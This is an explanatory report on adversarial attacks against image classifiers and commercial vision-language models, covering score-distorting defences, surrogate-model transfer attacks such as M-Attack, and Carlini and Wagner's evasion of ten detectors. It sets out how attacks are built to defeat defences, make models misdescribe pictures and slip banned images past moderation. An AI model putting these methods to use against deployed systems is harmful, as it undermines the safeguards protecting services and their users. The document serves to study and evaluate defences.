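Fu and colleagues argue for the defence on the grounds that its worst result is better than its rivals' worst results. But annealing succeeded almost as rarely on the undefended networks, where the ordinary attack succeeded on 85 to 98 per cent of pictures. Annealing is a weak attack that the defence happens to have little effect on, so it is a poor guide to how well a strong attack designed for the defence would do. Fu and colleagues call the outcome a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy,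 but this is true at most among the tactics they tried.

They also prove a limit on the ordinary attack, for a version that picks the upper line at random with probability p. If no step changes the true margin by more than s, the attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋, however many queries it uses. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.5, this limit is 1 in 2,048. The measured rates of 9 to 28 per cent are far higher, presumably because Square Attack takes larger steps and some pictures start with a margin below τ, which the proof excludes.

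Fu and colleagues advise against the random version because an attacker can repeat a query until both values appear and then follow the larger one, which always falls when the true margin falls. They say this takes five queries on average when the two values are equally likely. The correct average is three, with one query to get the first value and an average of two more to get the other.

The fixed version has a similar weakness that the paper's tests did not cover. In each interval, the lower line gives visible margins from b to b + hτ, and the upper line gives those from b + hτ to b + τ. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which line a visible margin came from and reverse the formula, whatever the slices are. For example, a visible margin of 0.95 is below hτ = 1.8, so it belongs to the lower line, and the true margin is (1.8 − 0.95)/0.3, or about 2.83.

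The owner can keep τ and h secret, but an attacker has only these two numbers to find. The attacker could query the model with a series of gradually changing pictures and try different pairs of values until the recovered margins also change gradually. Anyone who recovers the true margins can attack the model as if it were undefended.

### The Gradient Confusion Defense

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, set out to control the direction that an attacker would infer from the scores. Let f be the true difference between the top two probabilities and f̃ the difference in the returned ones. For each input x the defence looks for returned probabilities ỹ, in place of the true ones ŷ, that

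minimise ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

The first expression multiplies the two gradients value by value and adds up the results. It is positive if they point broadly the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. The second caps the total change in the probabilities at ξ, which was 0.5 in the tests.

Solving this exactly is impractical, because the gradient of f̃ depends on the answer being sought. The defence uses an approximation:

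1. Compute the Jacobian J, a table of how strongly each input value affects each logit.
2. Use it to work out the target −JᵀJ∇f, with the gradient taken with respect to the logits. This is the most misleading direction.
3. Search for probabilities within the limit whose implied gradient is as close as possible to the target.
4. Rescale them to add up to 1, and restore the original top label if it has changed.

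By this formula, the method can do little to protect a two-class model such as a spam filter. The implied gradient for such a model is always 2 × ỹ₁ × ỹ₂ times a fixed direction, so changing the probabilities can make the gradient smaller but cannot change its direction.

Javeri and colleagues used 1,000 pictures from each dataset, a budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per picture. They compared Square Attack with SignHunter, which estimates only the sign of each gradient value, and Bandits, which reuses its earlier estimates. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

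| Network and pictures | Attack | No defence | Gradient Confusion | Best rival defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 99% | 31% | 43% (AAA, sine) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SignHunter | 99% | 15% | 21% (random scaling) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bandits | 98% | 28% | 25% (random scaling) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Bandits | 87% | 36% | 38% (AAA, sine) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 98% | 34% | 27% (AAA, sine) |

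Accuracy did not fall, but answers took about 15 per cent longer. The defence did best on the older type of image network. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, the sine version of AAA was better against Square Attack.

The defence always gives the same answer to the same input, so averaging gains the attacker nothing. Javeri and colleagues tested averaging and the Pendulum attack against it on ViT-B/16. The better of the two reached a 30 per cent success rate, compared with 41 per cent against AAA and 36 per cent against random scaling. But the standard Square Attack reached 34 per cent on the same network, so the adapted attacks are weak evidence of what an attack designed for this defence could do.

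In Javeri and colleagues' theory, the defence slows attacks strongly if the true gradient and the one implied by the scores point in opposite directions, at an angle above 90 degrees. In their test on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the mean angle was only about 25 to 28 degrees, compared with 8 to 10 for AAA. A direction 28 degrees off still leads towards a wrong label, and by the paper's formula an attacker would misjudge only about 16 per cent of small random steps. The defence clearly lowers the success rates, but the measured misdirection is weaker than the theory requires.

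### Attacks that do not use the scores

None of the output-shaping methods moves the boundary between classes, so they don't reduce accuracy, but adversarial examples also keep their wrong labels. If the hundred-feature filter used any of these methods, an attacker who already knew the signs of the weights could still get the item past it by shifting each feature by 0.06. Adversarial images made on a surrogate model and label-only attacks still work as well as before.

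Chen and colleagues acknowledge that distorting the scores does not stop transfer or label-only attacks. They considered this acceptable because they regarded transfer attacks as unfeasible and label-only attacks as inefficient, needing thousands of queries where score-based attacks need dozens. That was a fair argument in 2022, but DPAttack's results on live services have weakened it considerably. An owner who distorts the scores today may only be pushing attackers towards a method that needs nearly as few queries.

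An attacker can also use distorted scores to train a copy of the model. Chen and colleagues tested QueryNet, an attack that builds surrogate models from the target's outputs. Within 100 queries, it cut the accuracy of their AAA-defended CIFAR-10 network to 50 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for an undefended network. The defence helped, but far less than it did against Square Attack.

### What honest users lose

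The best argument researchers give for altering scores is that some users need them, so the system cannot return only labels. A doctor may want to act only on confident predictions, and a monitoring system may treat a small gap between the top two classes' scores as a sign that an input is unlike the training data. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy and takes a great deal of computing, so for these users a module that more than halves the success rate of the most common attacks without changing the model is worth having, even if a determined attacker can bypass it.

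How much the user loses depends on the method. Random scaling with m between 0.5 and 10 could show the filter's score of 0.5 as anything from 56 to 99 per cent confidence, and repeating the query would give a different number. The Dashed Line Defense gives consistent answers, but they can differ sharply between inputs that are almost the same. If only the top two classes are counted, true margins of 3.00 and 2.85 both mean about 95 per cent confidence, but the user would see 98 per cent for one and 72 per cent for the other. A larger τ strengthens the defence but widens such gaps. Fu and colleagues recommend it where exact scores matter less.

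Gradient Confusion changed the probabilities most of the methods Javeri and colleagues compared. Its changes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for AAA. The 0.58 is above the limit of 0.5, possibly because the rescaling comes after the search. If all the probability that moved came from the top class, a confidence of 95 per cent would drop by half that total, to 66. Javeri and colleagues do not report calibration error, which would show whether the altered probabilities are still right on average.

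AAA is the exception because it improved calibration, but the direction-switching attacks broke it. Dashtbani and colleagues advise against relying on random scaling alone where decisions depend heavily on accurate confidence scores.

An owner can avoid part of this trade-off by showing scores only to trusted users. Proofpoint's customers could keep spam scores out of message headers, where strangers might read them. An image service could return exact scores to customers it has checked and only labels to everyone else. This protects the scores only as long as attackers cannot pass the check, and attacks that use only labels still require other defences.

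## Commercial vision-language models attacked through public image encoders

An attacker who develops an input on a surrogate model sends the target only the finished version, so query limits, fees and distorted scores offer almost no protection. Success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Since 2025, researchers have used freely published image models as surrogates to make the newest commercial AI systems describe a picture as something it does not show.

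### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the first practical demonstration of an attack on a remote neural network by someone who knew neither its design nor its training data. The attacker saw only labels and used them to train a surrogate, a form of model extraction like the later copying of Proofpoint's filter. The procedure had four steps:

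1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a neural network on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most affects the surrogate's output for that label. Then return to step 2.

The set doubles each time, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. The fourth step uses the queries where the surrogate's output changes fastest, where mistakes about the target's boundary matter most. When the team generated inputs from random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

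The first test was on MetaMind, a company whose service trained neural networks on data that customers uploaded. The team uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and got a classifier whose design they could not see. They then altered 10,000 other digits with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, using the gradients of a surrogate model, and the MetaMind classifier got 84 per cent of them wrong. When the surrogate started from 100 digits the team had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the error rate was 79 per cent. With surrogates built using 800 queries, the error rate was 96 per cent for a classifier trained on Amazon's service and 89 per cent for one trained on Google's.

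The targets were all models the team had trained on a simple ten-class task, not the companies' own products. The perturbation budget was 0.3, six times that of the later photograph tests. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google target used the Prediction API, which learns from the customer's data, whereas they attacked the ready-made Cloud Vision service.

Attacks made on the surrogates transferred well even though the surrogates were poor classifiers. The two built for MetaMind recognised only 81 and 67 per cent of unaltered digits, compared with 95 per cent for the target. Papernot and colleagues' figures suggest that the surrogate's design still mattered, although they concluded that its effect was limited. At a budget of 0.4, a surrogate with the same design as the target fooled it 76 per cent of the time, while eight other designs managed between 43 and 66 per cent. Larger budgets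 closed most of this gap. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) showed that examples also transferred between different kinds of model, including neural networks and decision trees.

### Why an imperfect copy is enough

An attacker without access to the hundred-feature filter can train a similar one on other data and use its weights as a guide, even if some of the signs are wrong. For the item that scored 0.5, the table extends the earlier calculation, which used a copy with 80 correct signs, to better and worse copies.

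| Signs the surrogate gets right | Fall in the score | Shift per feature must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10ε | 0.050 |
| 90 | 8ε | 0.063 |
| 80 | 6ε | 0.083 |
| 60 | 2ε | 0.250 |
| 50 | 0 | no shift works |

A surrogate helps the attacker only if it is right clearly more often than a coin toss. The attacker can then make up for its mistakes with a larger change to the image.

Separately trained models agree this often because they learn from similar data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that data contain many "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right class well but that a tiny change can reverse. Because these features belong to the data, classifiers trained on independent samples tend to learn the same ones, and an example that exploits such a feature in one classifier also works on the others. The paper's experiments supported this,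 since the model designs that learned best from a training set built around one classifier's non-robust features were also the ones its adversarial examples fooled most often.

The same reasoning applies to the filter. If a feature is more common in malicious files everywhere, two companies with different collections of files will both give it a positive weight. Their signs will differ mainly on features that carry little evidence, and those features get small weights. With unequal weights, an attacker who gets 20 signs wrong would therefore probably lose less than the 40 per cent shown in the table.

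*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) lists factors besides similar class boundaries that affect how well adversarial examples transfer. They transfer better between models of similar design, and from models that are accurate but relatively small. The effect of similar design fits the non-robust features account, since such networks are likely to learn similar patterns from the same data.

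### Attacking a model through its eyes

A vision-language model writes answers to questions about pictures. Its two main parts are an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a language model, which writes an answer from them. If the encoder produces the embeddings of a different picture, the language model cannot correct the error because it has no other access to the original.

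Many image encoders are public. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same version of CLIP, while BLIP-2 uses a relative called EVA-CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have their own encoders. Because LLaVA's encoder is public, an attacker can compute gradients through it directly. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose their encoders, so attackers use public ones as surrogates.

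For years, attacks built on public models worked badly when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, as in the early attempt on Clarifai's service. A 2023 attack on Google's chatbot Bard succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported success rates above 90 per cent on several of OpenAI's models.

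Their method, M-Attack, starts with the picture to be altered, x, and a picture t of whatever the model should describe instead. It looks for a change δ that will

maximise the average over encoders f of cos(f(crop of x + δ), f(crop of t))

with no colour value changing by more than ε. Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. At each of 300 steps, the attack cuts a random piece covering at least half of each picture, enlarges it to full size, measures the similarity in three public CLIP encoders, and moves each colour value in the cut piece by one level out of 255 in the direction that raises it. The commercial model receives nothing until the picture is finished.

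Most of the improvement came from random cropping. Earlier attacks aligned the whole altered picture with the whole target, which gave the highest similarity on the public encoders but the lowest success on the commercial models, because the changes fitted the public encoders too closely. Those changes were spread almost evenly over the picture, and about a fifth of the commercial models' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Random cropping requires every large piece of the picture to resemble the target on its own, so recognisable details build up, especially near the centre.

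Using several encoders also mattered, and removing all but one cut success by about 40 per cent. In the filter example, if three surrogates each get 80 of 100 signs right and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote gets about 90 right. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one surrogate. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) found this pattern in attacks on GPT-4o. Two surrogates succeeded 13 and 16 per cent of the time separately and 41 per cent together, but a third and a fourth added only two points each.

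### What counts as success

Li and colleagues measured success in two ways. In the first, the commercial model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model rates how similar the descriptions are. An attack counts as a success if the rating is above 0.3. In the second, people list keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and the researchers count how many appear in the commercial model's description of the altered picture. The table shows results for 100 pictures and a budget of 16/255, or about 0.06.

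| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least a quarter of keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |

The headline rate of over 90 per cent thus means that the description resembled the target's, but seldom matched it in full. When *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) raised the similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.8, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 22 per cent. The paper's own attack reached 54 per cent on GPT-4o, but 18 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 25 to 31 per cent on Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and Claude 4.7. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), whose attack uses a model's responses as a guide, found a similar drop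 on GPT-5, from 97 per cent at the most lenient threshold tested to 28 per cent at 0.8.

The right threshold depends on the attacker's purpose. Making a model report a particular scene requires a close match. To get a banned picture past a moderation system, the attacker needs a description that omits the banned content, and a loose resemblance to a harmless picture might be enough. Meeting the 0.3 threshold does not guarantee that omission, because a description that mentions both the real content and the target could pass.

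### The newest systems

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved M-Attack after finding that the directions it computed at consecutive steps were almost unrelated, even when the two crops overlapped heavily, so the steps interfered with one another. They attributed this to the encoders, which are vision transformers. These divide a picture into a fixed grid of square patches, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch.

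Their remedy was to average over K crops at each step. If σ² is the variance of the direction from a single crop and ρ the average correlation between the errors of different crops, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, this variance is 0.19σ², less than a fifth of the original. The new version, M-Attack-V2, also aims at two extra pictures similar to the target and uses a fourth CLIP encoder. The next table gives its success on 100 pairs of pictures, with the same budget and the 0.3 threshold. The last column shows the results when the attackers added two public encoders from outside the CLIP family.

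| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | V2, all keywords | V2 with two more encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% | 99% |

The figures for the GPT-6 models are rough. In another of the paper's tests, apparently with the same settings, the pictures fooled GPT-6 Luna 58 per cent of the time instead of 76, and GPT-6 Astra 68 per cent instead of 60. With 1,000 pairs, the rates were 53 per cent for Astra, 52 for Sol and 61 for Luna.

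Newer models are not consistently safer. The original M-Attack succeeded on 29 per cent of pictures with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on 85 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 67 per cent on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs for each. The best earlier attack averaged 45 per cent. OpenAI's models seem to have improved, since M-Attack-V2 had fooled GPT-5 on all 100 pictures at its low reasoning setting, although a different model judged those earlier tests.

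Reasoning did not help much either. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected something odd in a picture and zoomed in on it, but its final answer still matched the attacker's target. The attack succeeded on 98 per cent of pictures.

Smaller perturbation budgets reduced success. M-Attack-V2 fooled the three GPT-6 models 44 to 51 per cent of the time at 8/255 and 13 to 20 per cent at 4/255, though at 4/255 it still succeeded 57 per cent of the time against Grok 4.7. People who knew that some pictures were altered identified 42 per cent of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27 per cent at 8/255. They wrongly suspected 2 per cent of the unaltered ones at 16/255 and 7 per cent at 8/255.

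### Mitigations on the encoder's side

These companies already keep their encoders private. The tables above show the limits of this defence, but it does have some effect. In a preliminary test, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports that a CLIP-based attack succeeded on 82 per cent of attempts when the target used CLIP, but on 52 per cent with EVA-CLIP, 45 per cent with Google's SigLIP and 39 per cent with InternViT. Fine-tuning a public encoder on private data probably gives less protection than training a different one. If fine-tuning reversed ten of the filter's signs, an attacker with the public version would need a shift of 0.063 instead of 0.05.

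Choosing a type of model to which attacks transfer less easily, one of ENISA's controls, depends on which surrogates the attacker has. Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of public encoders on three older models:

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
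| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

Claude 3.7 would have seemed robust to anyone who tested it with only the first three pairs. An attacker can find the fourth without inside information, using a few public encoders and some trial pictures. Attacks built on DINOv2 worked on GPT-4o nearly as well as those built on CLIP, even though DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions. Making the final picture takes no queries to the target, but the researchers chose their set of encoders by how well it did against commercial models, so the claim that these attacks never query the target is only partly true.

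An owner can also combine several models, but averaging their scores does not help the filter. If the surrogate has 80 signs right against each of three filters, every score falls by 6ε, and so does the average. Comparing the descriptions from two different models would expose an attack that fools only one. But if the same 100 pictures went to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which failed on 97 and 98, at least 95 must have fooled both. A second model is therefore useful only if it is much harder to fool.

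Another defence is to clean the picture before it reaches the encoder. JPEG compression had little effect, leaving M-Attack-V2 with 97 per cent success on GPT-4o and 68 per cent on Claude 3.7. DiffPure, a stronger method, adds noise to the picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. With a little noise, success on GPT-4o fell to 72 per cent, and at three times that noise setting it fell to 7 per cent. At that strength the process comes close to drawing a new picture, and Zhao and colleagues give no figures for how well the models described unattacked pictures after the same treatment.

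Adversarial training addresses the cause by teaching the encoder not to rely on the brittle patterns it shares with surrogates. The evidence from Papernot and colleagues is old and covers only handwritten digits, but it shows that the changes used in training have to be at least as large as the attacker's. When they trained a network against changes of up to 0.3, attacks from a surrogate succeeded 1 per cent of the time at that size and 10 per cent of the time at 0.4. When they trained it against changes of 0.15, the same attacks succeeded 39 and 71 per cent of the time. For an encoder that must handle any photograph, such training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy. OpenAI may have done something of this kind for GPT-6, but a different encoder design could also explain its lower attack success rates.

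### Whether a secret design makes a model safer

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this standard, ENISA's advice to publish less about a model offers weak protection. Papernot and colleagues made a similar argument about hiding a model's gradients, and tested it on defensive distillation, which flattens the gradients. The Fast Gradient Sign Method failed when they applied it directly to the defended network, but succeeded when they used gradients from an ordinary surrogate model.

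The same experiments also give some support to secrecy. Hiding the encoder roughly halved the success of the CLIP-based attack, and an attacker working from an imperfect copy of the filter has to make a change two thirds larger. Publishing a model is also irreversible. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can practise on them in private for as long as they like, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo, and later corrections don't change those copies. A company with no robust encoder to switch to has good reason to keep its current one secret.

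Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than keeping a key secret protects a cipher. A key is a small random secret that only its owner holds and can replace in a moment. A model's weak directions come largely from patterns that every large collection of photographs contains, so anyone who trains on similar pictures learns many of them without stealing the weights. Google's defence of Magika is closer to cryptography, because Google published the original network and relied on a small set of secrets to protect the new version.

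Openness lets outsiders test a system. Zhao and colleagues could attack closed models through their ordinary interfaces, but they could not see why GPT-6 resisted better than Grok. Public weights would let others find out and copy whatever worked. The case for secrecy is weakest for a closed product that runs a public image encoder unchanged, because outsiders cannot examine the whole product, while an attacker who guesses which encoder it uses can compute that encoder's exact gradients.

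## Ten detectors of adversarial examples, retested in 2017

Blacklight and similar detectors look for series of queries, so they cannot help when an attacker prepares a picture on surrogate models and sends only that one. The owner can still check whether the picture is an adversarial example, which is the first control on ENISA's list. This looks easier than classifying the picture correctly, because a detector only has to detect that someone has altered it, not work out what it really shows. The system can then refuse the picture or pass it to a person.

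Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detectors that other researchers had proposed in seven papers over the previous year.

### Why an altered input might look odd

Researchers who built these detectors hoped that a statistical test could distinguish adversarial examples from natural inputs. Attackers use the model's gradients to choose their changes, and ordinary photographs are not produced that way, so a test might detect the changes even if a person cannot see them.

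The hundred-feature filter shows how faint that trace can be. Suppose that each feature varies independently around its usual value, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A simple detector adds up how far an item lies from the usual values:

D = Σ ((feature − usual value) / 0.5)²

Each of the 100 terms averages 1 for natural items, so D averages 100. If the features follow a bell curve, D has a standard deviation of about 14. The evasive shift of 0.05 is a tenth of a feature's standard deviation, so it raises the average of each term by 0.1² = 0.01 and the average of D by 1. With a threshold of 136, the detector flags 1 per cent of natural items and about 1.2 per cent of altered ones.

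Cruder attacks are easier to detect. Moving a single feature by 5 lowers the score as much as the faint shift does, but it adds 100 to D, about seven standard deviations. The Cylance-style attack, which moves ten features by 0.6 each, adds about 14, or one standard deviation.

Adding features does not improve this detector. With 10,000 of them, an item whose score is one standard deviation above zero reaches the boundary with a shift of only 0.005 per feature. That shift again adds 1 to D, but the standard deviation of D rises to about 141.

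Real data gives a detector more to work with. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so small changes might form a combination that natural pictures never contain. The ten detectors looked for such signs in four ways:

- **Another network.** Three methods trained a neural network to separate natural pictures from adversarial ones. One gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples, one trained a separate network on the pictures, and one trained a network on the values inside the classifier's layers.
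- **Principal components.** Three methods used principal component analysis, which redescribes each picture in terms of the directions in which the data vary, ordered from the most variable to the least.
- **Comparison with natural data.** Maximum mean discrepancy tests whether two sets of pictures come from the same source. Kernel density estimation measures how close a picture lies to training pictures with the same label, using the values in the network's last hidden layer.
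- **Disturbing the calculation.** One method uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and measures how much the answers vary. The other blurs each picture before the classifier processes it.

### Putting the detector into the attack

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it worked but had to train a copy on different data. Against an unprotected classifier, their attack searches for the altered picture x′ that minimises

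‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared ℓ2 size of the change. The term ℓ measures how far the classifier is from giving the label the attacker wants, and the attack tries different values of c to balance the two. The attack has no fixed perturbation budget and looks for the smallest change that works, so a useful defence makes this change much larger.

To evade a detector that is a separate network, they merged it with the ten-class classifier into a model with eleven classes. The ordinary classes keep their logits, and the eleventh class, "adversarial", gets

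(d + 1) × (highest ordinary logit)

where d is the detector's output, which is positive for inputs that it flags. Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 8. If d is 0.5, the adversarial class gets 12 and wins. If d is −0.25, it gets 6 and the ordinary class wins. The attacker then runs the usual attack on the merged model and asks for an ordinary wrong label. Any picture that gets this label has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

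If part of the objective varies by several orders of magnitude, no value of c balances the terms, and the search fails even though adversarial examples exist. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious objective often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

### What happened on digits and photographs

They ran the tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The distances in the table are the average ℓ2 sizes of the successful changes. For an unprotected MNIST network, the distance was 2.05.

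| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST: 98.5% caught. CIFAR-10: 70% caught, 40% false alarms | MNIST: distance 2.26. CIFAR-10: less than 5% larger |
| Network on the picture | MNIST: 98% caught. CIFAR-10: as above | MNIST: distance 2.31. CIFAR-10: less than 5% larger |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: distance 34% larger |
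| Principal components of the picture | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Failed on MNIST too |
| Classifier that uses only the leading components | Not tested separately | MNIST: less robust than an ordinary image network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage, MNIST: 62% caught, 37% false alarms. CIFAR-10: 56% and 40% | Not needed |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Failed on both | Not needed |
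| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: distance 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST: 75% caught. CIFAR-10: 95% caught | MNIST: distance 3.68. CIFAR-10: about five times larger |
| Blurring | MNIST: undid 80% of the weakest examples | No increase in distance |

Weak tests had made several of the detectors look more effective than they were. The detector network that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99 per cent of examples from the Fast Gradient Sign Method and another early attack. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack it caught 81 per cent, and it also wrongly flagged more than a quarter of natural pictures as adversarial. Seven of the ten methods had no published code, so the two researchers had to rebuild them before testing.

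The principal component result on MNIST shows that a detector can work for the wrong reason. Adversarial digits put far more weight on the least variable components than natural digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the attack changing pixels at the border of the picture, which is almost always blank in natural digits. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. If ten of the filter's features are always zero in natural items, any shift in them reveals the attack, but the attacker can still evade the filter by shifting each of the other 90 by just over 0.056 instead of 0.05.

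On MNIST, kernel density estimation forced attackers to change the pictures the most, enough for people to begin noticing. Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial digit, then adjusted it until its density was higher than that of half the training pictures. They needed only 100 randomly chosen training pictures to estimate the density. On CIFAR-10 they did not have to adapt their attack, because the detector already rated 80 per cent of adversarial examples as more typical than the originals.

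Dropout held up best across both collections. The detector runs the network 30 times with different parts switched off and computes

U = average of ‖answer‖² − ‖average answer‖²

where each answer is a list of class probabilities. If every run gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, U is zero. If half the runs give 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half 0.1 and 0.9, U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, far above the threshold of 0.02 that the researchers used on MNIST.

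Carlini and Wagner's first attack on this detector, which used the merged-model formula, left 60 per cent of the adversarial examples detectable. They then fixed a set of randomly thinned networks and searched for a picture that all of them would give the same wrong label, because U is small when the runs agree. This succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and the changes to CIFAR-10 pictures were still invisible. Even so, they considered dropout the only method they had not completely broken. It makes attacking a fully known network almost as hard as making an example that transfers to an unknown one.

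### The detector ENISA suggested in 2021

ENISA gives one example of a tool for detecting adversarial examples, a small network that developers train and attach to the main one. ENISA's annex cites a 2017 paper by Metzen and colleagues. This detector is the network on inner layers in the table. Carlini and Wagner had evaded it four years before ENISA published its list, but the entry includes no warning about that result.

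Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from another neural network were the least effective of all the methods they tested. An attack that can fool one network can usually fool two. Keeping the detector's weights secret helps little. When they trained two such detectors on different halves of the data, adversarial examples made against one evaded the other 84 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of the time when the changes to the inputs were 28 per cent larger.

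### What a 1 per cent false alarm rate means

Even a detector that nobody tries to evade can be impractical, because benign inputs usually far outnumber hostile ones. If a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are hostile, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the hostile inputs and flags 1 per cent of the benign ones raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes a minute to check, checking them all takes 21 people a full working day. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

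Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report how many attacks a detector catches at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Readers can then compare detectors, which a single accuracy figure does not allow, but a service like this one needs a much lower false alarm rate. ENISA mentions false positives only in a footnote, which warns that they "might have adverse effect".

Detectors look more reliable on the usual test sets than they would be in use. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a test of a detector for vision-language models on equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, with a target false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. If a detector caught 90 per cent of attacks at that rate, 98 per cent of its alerts on such a test set would be real. In the service with a million inputs a day, fewer than one in 200 would be.

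A detector with many false alarms is still useful for selecting inputs for a slower check. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, 81 hostile inputs and about 100 legitimate ones remain each day, which one person could review. If both checks look for the same kind of oddity, they will make many of the same mistakes, and the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

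### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt ambitious claims about detectors. He proved that anyone with a detector that is robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2. A robust detector here means a classifier that may also refuse an input. It has to label the original correctly, and for every altered version within ε it has to either refuse or give the correct label. The construction takes two steps:

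1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it refuses, search the inputs within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.

If an attacker has moved a natural input x by at most ε/2, the search in step 2 always finds something, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, and within that distance the detector never accepts an input with a wrong label, so the label is correct. Engineers use the same reasoning for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

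The hundred-feature filter becomes such a detector if it refuses to judge any item that scores between −0.4 and 0.4. A shift of 0.08 per feature takes the malicious item from 0.5 to −0.3, which the filter refuses. If the attacker shifts each feature by only 0.04, the item scores 0.1 and the filter still refuses it. A search within 0.04 per feature of this shifted item reaches scores between −0.3 and 0.5. The filter accepts only the items that score above 0.4, and it correctly labels them malicious.

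When the filter refuses to judge inputs too close to the boundary, the attacker needs a shift of just over 0.09 instead of 0.05. But if natural scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the filter refuses 58 per cent of honest items. Tramèr also proved the converse of his result, that a robust classifier gives a detector that is robust to changes twice as large. Like the filter here, that detector refuses inputs too close to a boundary, so it loses accuracy on honest inputs.

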